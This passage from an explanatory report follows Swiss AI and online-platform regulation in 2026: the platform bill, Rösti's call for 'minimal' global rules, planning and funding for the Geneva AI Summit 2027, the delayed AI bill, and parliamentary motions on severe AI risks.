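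The sharpest criticism was that the draft neglected children. Kinderschutz Schweiz's *Bundesrat Rösti hat Kinder und Jugendliche vergessen* (2026), a joint statement by child and youth organisations, accused Rösti in its title of having forgotten them and said that the draft relied too much on self-regulation. The government's own youth commission, the EKKJ, was milder. In *Bundesgesetz über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen (KomPG)* (2026), it welcomed the draft but regretted its lack of specific protection for minors. By July the criticism had become more personal, and Lengacher's *«Rösti hat sich den Tech-Konzernen gebeugt»* (2026) quoted in its headline the charge that he had bowed to the technology companies.

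In September 2026 Rösti had the bill taken off the Federal Council's agenda at short notice, according to the columnist Reto Vogt (2026), who cites the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* in *Überfahren*. The postponement is one of the few actions in this record that were Rösti's own, but it is unclear from it whether he wanted a weaker bill or more time to revise it. About five weeks later, on 14 October, the Federal Council agreed on a stricter version.

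Under the bill, large platforms and search engines would have to assess the risks they create for minors and take measures to reduce them. They would not be allowed to show minors advertising based on profiling, as La Télé's *Protection des mineurs suisses sur les réseaux sociaux renforcée* (2026) reported. Users would be able to report any content they suspect is illegal. DETEC has until the end of June 2027 to prepare the dispatch to parliament, so none of these duties is in force. In *Eine Wildwestinsel mitten in Europa*, a comment in the left-wing weekly *WOZ*, Albisser (2026) complained that the government had left the companies' business models untouched, but preferred the bill to no rules.

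### Stricter on platforms than on AI

The platform bill fits the government's sector-based policy in form, since it regulates communications and not other uses of AI. But it is much tougher than the narrower way of implementing the AI Convention, under which existing authorities could investigate but not penalise. It also follows the EU closely, including the maximum penalty of 6 per cent, although eight months earlier the Federal Council had declined to copy the EU AI Act.

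The most likely explanation is the difference in who would bear the cost. The 10 per cent threshold exempts small and medium-sized companies and puts almost all the burden on a few foreign corporations, most of which already follow similar rules in the EU. A Swiss version of the AI Act would have affected domestic manufacturers, employers and software firms. The platform bill is still lighter than its European model, the Digital Services Act, which also covers smaller services and requires the largest ones to reduce a wide range of risks. The Swiss government has added such a duty only for risks to minors.

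### The advisory board of February 2026

The government was meanwhile considering voluntary measures for AI itself. On 10 February 2026, as the consultation on the platform bill was ending, Rösti chaired a meeting of the digital policy advisory board on how to implement the AI Convention. Participants discussed industry commitments, codes of ethics and technical standards, and heard ideas on self-regulation from the media and energy industries, both of which fall within Rösti's department.

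The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) paraphrases Rösti as saying that transparency and traceability were key to public confidence in AI, and that everyone should have room to innovate, but not at the expense of fundamental rights. This is close to the Federal Council's official position. His emphasis on transparency, which officials had identified as one of the main gaps in Swiss law, is a little more specific than his earlier remarks about opportunities and risks.

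The participants, who came from politics, business, academia and civil society, broadly welcomed the combination of legislation and non-binding measures. They argued that laws usually take several years, while an industry can adopt a code much sooner. But the participants change from meeting to meeting and the responsible department helps to organise the meetings, so their approval is limited evidence of wider support. A voluntary code would also give a rejected job applicant no legal right to an explanation, and officials had already concluded in the overview that self-regulation alone would not satisfy the convention.

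## The delayed AI bill and the dispute over global rules, March to December 2026

Geneva hosted two large AI meetings in the same week of July 2026. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July, with thousands of participants from 170 countries. On 8 July Rösti opened AI for Good, a yearly summit on useful applications of AI that Switzerland hosts with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. He spoke at both meetings and to the press, and was more specific about global rules than he had been in 2023.

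### "Minimal" rules from the United Nations

At the UN meeting, Rösti said that AI governance must put people at the centre and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). In UN language, "multi-stakeholder" means that companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. The term does not specify what rules they should write.

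His speech two days later was mostly a welcome. Rösti (2026), in *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, listed fields where AI already helps, such as healthcare and disaster response, and said its development must remain trustworthy, inclusive and centred on human needs. He did not mention regulation, but he said that responsible innovation and technological progress "are not competing objectives, they reinforce one another". That is sometimes true, since a hospital is more likely to buy a tested diagnostic tool, although someone has to pay for the testing.

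He was much more direct with journalists the same day. Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026) reports that he said it was up to the United Nations to present "minimal" regulation and that nobody should overdo it. He thought the industry should have a system for certifying companies that follow good practice. He expected concrete measures from the AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027, but did not want its closing message to focus on AI's threats.

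António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had taken a different tone when he opened the Global Dialogue on the Monday, repeating that governments needed to regulate AI quickly. He also warned that by 2030 data centres would have a larger carbon footprint than all but five countries and would use about as much water as all of sub-Saharan Africa.

The two men's positions are partly compatible. Both want the UN to play a part, and governments could probably agree on a short list of rules sooner than on a long one. They differ on how much regulation is needed and how much to emphasize the dangers. Guterres used his opening speech to warn of them, while Rösti does not want warnings to dominate the summit's final message.

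It is unclear what "minimal" means. It could be a non-binding declaration, a few bans, or strict duties for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) quotes the same word and reports Rösti's view that international governance is good if it stays minimal. In 2023 he had said only that the UN could play a part.

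The certification idea is also undeveloped. In a typical scheme, an outside assessor checks a company against a published standard and issues a certificate, which customers can ask to see. This works best when the customers are careful buyers, such as banks and hospitals. Rösti did not specify who would write the standard, who would assess companies against it, or whether a company could operate without a certificate. Certifying a company's practices is different from testing what its AI models can do.

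Rösti acknowledged that Switzerland has little influence compared with the United States and China, which together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI capacity, according to Corriere del Ticino. He thought Switzerland could still offer useful advice as a neutral intermediary. Global rules would achieve little without the United States and China, which is probably the best practical argument for a short text, though it does not mean the rules should be weak.

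### What Switzerland wants from the Geneva summit

Hosting the summit seems to have been partly Rösti's own initiative. In Paris in February 2025, he told journalists that Switzerland could hold an AI summit in Geneva in 2026, but that the government still had to discuss it (Swissinfo, *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*). The Federal Council backed the idea on 25 June 2025, but for 2027. India, the 2026 host, had a say in who would host next, and other countries were also interested. In February 2026 Guy Parmelin, that year's Swiss president, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would be the host (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

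The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It will be the fifth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and encouraging its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. She is to help shape the summit's direction and bring in senior participants. The preparatory events are called "Road to Geneva".

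Rösti openly sees the summit as a way to promote Switzerland as a business location. At a forum in Bern on 15 September 2026, he said the country should show that it "offers the best basis for investing in AI projects". Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) describes this as his main goal. He expected business and research to handle the "innovation" half of the theme and assigned "trust" mainly to the state. He also said that one country could not answer many of the open questions about AI regulation alone.

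The government's internal reasoning was broader. Planning papers from Rösti's department (UVEK in German) and the foreign ministry (EDA), collected in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), show that the two departments wanted to display Swiss research, encourage small companies to use AI and present the country as a bridge-builder between rival powers.

They also wanted to defend Geneva. According to the papers, UN headquarters was trying to move parts of its digital policy to New York, Gulf states and European countries were trying to attract international organisations, and American policy was shrinking the UN's offices. This helps to explain why Rösti told the press in July that he was "rather proud" that Geneva had won the first Global Dialogue against competition from New York. The second will take place in the United States in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit.

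The departments' aims covered risks including discrimination, opaque decisions, misuse of sensitive data and unequal access to computing power. They left out severe dangers from the most capable models, although according to the papers such dangers were the reason for the first summit, at Bletchley. UVEK and EDA noted that the Paris summit had promoted France as a technology centre and moved the emphasis to opportunities. Rösti's plans are closer to that emphasis than to Bletchley's focus on severe dangers.

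Thomas Schneider, the OFCOM vice-director who chaired the negotiations on the AI Convention, emphasized diplomacy more. The summary of an interview with him by Lombardini, in *Genf als Bühne*, describes Switzerland as wanting both to be a fair mediator between the power blocs and to present its sector-based approach to the world. These aims can conflict, because a government promoting its own regulatory model and market may find it harder to persuade others that it has no stake in the result.

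The summit is cheap compared with earlier ones in the series. A draft budget from December 2025 put the cost at 4.9 million francs, or 5.4 million with a reserve, while Britain had spent about 43 million and France about 11 million. DETEC was to contribute 2 million francs and the foreign ministry 1.4 million in staff and services. The Federal Council had ruled out extra money from the general budget, so the organisers had to find the remaining 2 million within the administration or outside it. By the time of the interim report, cantons, companies, foundations and universities had pledged 2.5 million, of which 1.75 million was confirmed by contract or in writing.

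The plans offered sponsors who paid at least 250,000 francs a place on a panel in the official programme, six admissions to the main summit and two seats at a dinner for executives. Admission to the main summit is otherwise by invitation. The organisers said they would treat all interested sponsors equally and require a link to Switzerland. But a company that new rules would affect could still pay to speak at a summit about those rules, and a small consumer group probably could not afford to.

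The draft budget set aside 575,000 francs for communications and 85,000 for the working groups that are to prepare the content. The second figure is lower partly because online meetings cost almost nothing and officials' salaries are not included. The groups could matter more than anything else in the budget, as the organisers hoped they would settle declarations or other agreements before the ministers arrived.

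The two departments had originally proposed a meeting of ministers, partly because heads of state and government would add several million francs in security and protocol costs. But in July 2026 Rösti said that Switzerland would invite the leaders of the previous host countries and of neighbouring states, along with ministers responsible for AI from elsewhere. If several leaders accept, the original budget will not be enough, because it did not cover the extra security.

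### The AI bill slips to spring 2027

Work on Switzerland's own rules was moving more slowly. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of interim results, which formally acknowledges the work without approving or changing it. The consultation on the AI bill, which it had ordered for the end of 2026, is now due to start in spring 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications gives no reason for the new date. The simplest explanation is that the drafting took longer than expected, but the government has not confirmed this in its account of the work.

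The new date is awkward because a three-month consultation opening in April would still be running when the summit begins on 21 June. Switzerland would be presenting its approach to foreign governments while its own cantons and parties were still commenting on the draft.

The bill will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Four of the five were predictable from the gaps that officials had found. The exception is non-discrimination, where officials had not considered new rules a condition of ratification. The new non-discrimination rules might bind only public bodies, or they might also help a job applicant whom a private employer's software has marked down because of her age.

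According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026), the government intends to limit general rules to areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination, and to make other amendments as sector-specific as possible. In February 2025, the government had named only data protection as an example of such an area. If the longer list is reliable, the general rules may form the core of the bill, with the sector-specific changes supplementing them.

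None of the topics is specific to the most capable AI models, as might be expected in a bill that implements a human rights convention. A duty to assess risks could apply to such a model if, for instance, a public authority used it. But the bill as described mainly covers how organisations use AI on people, not what a developer must do before releasing a very powerful system.

### Sector measures and voluntary codes

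OFCOM published the interim results in two documents. One is a report on sector-specific measures, for which it surveyed all federal agencies about what they were doing and planning in fields such as transport, energy, health and the media. The survey follows one from spring 2024. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes it as a stocktake of where authorities work with AI and where there are risks.

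Such a stocktake creates no duties. Some measures in this area need no new law, such as the federal police's contract terms on responsible AI. Others are only planned, and any that require amending a statute must go through the same long procedure as the AI bill. The number of measures listed is therefore a poor guide to how much protection people have now.

The other document, which OFCOM calls a toolkit, is a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. It provides ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a process for drawing up the commitments. A retailers' association, for example, might start with a short version that commits its members to telling people when they use AI, and later adopt a longer one that sets out who is responsible for checking the software. Adopting a code is voluntary, and each association can decide what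 to put in it.

The value of a code therefore depends on which companies sign it and who checks that they follow it. The companies most willing to sign are often those that already behave well. Rösti's certification system could help with checking if the assessor were independent. But he proposed it in July for the industry as a whole, and neither OFCOM's description of the guide nor his reported remarks connect the certification system to the guide.

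The guide and the report are also only part of what DETEC was supposed to deliver. The Federal Council had asked it for a plan for non-binding measures by the end of 2026, covering industry standards, guidelines and sector dialogues as well as codes. OFCOM called the two documents initial results and still described the plan as a goal.

### Parliament asks about severe risks

By autumn, some members of parliament wanted the summit to focus on the dangers of AI, a focus Rösti had seemed keen to avoid. They were concerned about the most capable models, which might, for example, help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In September, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of highly capable AI, although critics saw their plan as a sham solution (Reich, 2026, *Staatschefs fordern eine strenge Kontrolle von KI*).

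*Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that on 2 October National Council members from all parliamentary groups called on the government to make global AI risks the summit's main subject. They included members of Rösti's own party, the Swiss People's Party. They wanted the Federal Council to work actively towards minimum standards for the risks of the most capable models, with Switzerland taking the lead. The article's headline describes Rösti as wanting "weak" regulation, which is harsher than his own word, "minimal".

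Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat from Schaffhausen, went further in the autumn session, filing a motion with 14 co-signatories entitled "International rules for severe AI risks". The motion would instruct the Federal Council to use the Geneva summit to start an international process towards a legally binding agreement on controlling severe risks from especially capable AI. The agreement was to be "as ambitious as possible". The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, though it partly shared the concern behind it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

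The motion is more modest than its title suggests, because it calls for the start of a process, not a finished treaty in two days. A binding agreement would have an advantage over voluntary promises, under which a developer that slows down to test its models can lose ground to one that does not. But getting countries to join would be difficult. Negotiators had already loosened the AI Convention's wording on private companies to attract countries outside Europe. An ambitious treaty on the most capable models would require more of the United States and China, which have most of the relevant capacity.

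The Federal Council's collective opposition fits Rösti's call for minimal rules, but parliament can still adopt a motion against the government's advice. A motion binds the government only if both chambers adopt it.

A second initiative is easy to confuse with de Ventura's. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, describes a "multiple motion", which several members file in parallel, and says it has backing from all parliamentary groups. It calls for a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it. Andrey (2026) reports in *Parldigi direkt* that the Federal Council hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it. The government opposed de Ventura's motion, so the two must be separate. The call of 2 October probably belongs with Andrey's motion, since both had support from every group, but the reports do not explicitly link them.

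The government's differing replies suggest that it is willing to aim higher at the summit, but not to let parliament commit it to seeking a binding treaty. Supporting Andrey's motion may also mean revisiting the rule against extra federal money. Andrey says the government has begun to speak more ambitiously about the summit at public events, but he helped bring the motion and has an interest in presenting it as a success.

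Andrey wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemical and biological substances. He also wants independent testing, because developers now largely test their own models. He suggests that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could do for AI what the Spiez laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards, and that Geneva could become for AI what Basel is for banking.

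The Basel comparison suggests an option between Rösti's position and de Ventura's. Banking supervisors from different countries negotiate the Basel standards, and each country then writes them into its own law. The standards are not a treaty and don't legally bind states, but standards of this kind can still be demanding. They work partly because banks need access to each other's markets and because national supervisors have the power to inspect banks. Few countries have an equivalent supervisor for AI developers. Independent testing would go further than certifying good practice, since the testers would examine the models themselves.

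A new parliamentary group on AI, founded at about the same time, has a different purpose. Its members want to learn from practitioners through visits and two events a year during parliamentary sessions. Just under 30 of the 246 members of parliament have joined, and Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party is the group's president. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reports that they timed the founding to come before the consultation and the summit. Blunschy called for good conditions for innovation and clear guardrails "where they are necessary", which is close to the government's position.

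The American software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, support the group. The group may help members understand the AI bill when it reaches them, but they will learn partly from organisations with a commercial interest in the bill's contents. The group has not joined the demand for rules on severe risks, though individual members may have.

The group planned its first event for the winter session, which runs from 30 November to 18 December 2026, according to the calendar of SVP Zug (2026), the Zug branch of Rösti's party. As of 5 December, there were no reports of a vote on either motion.
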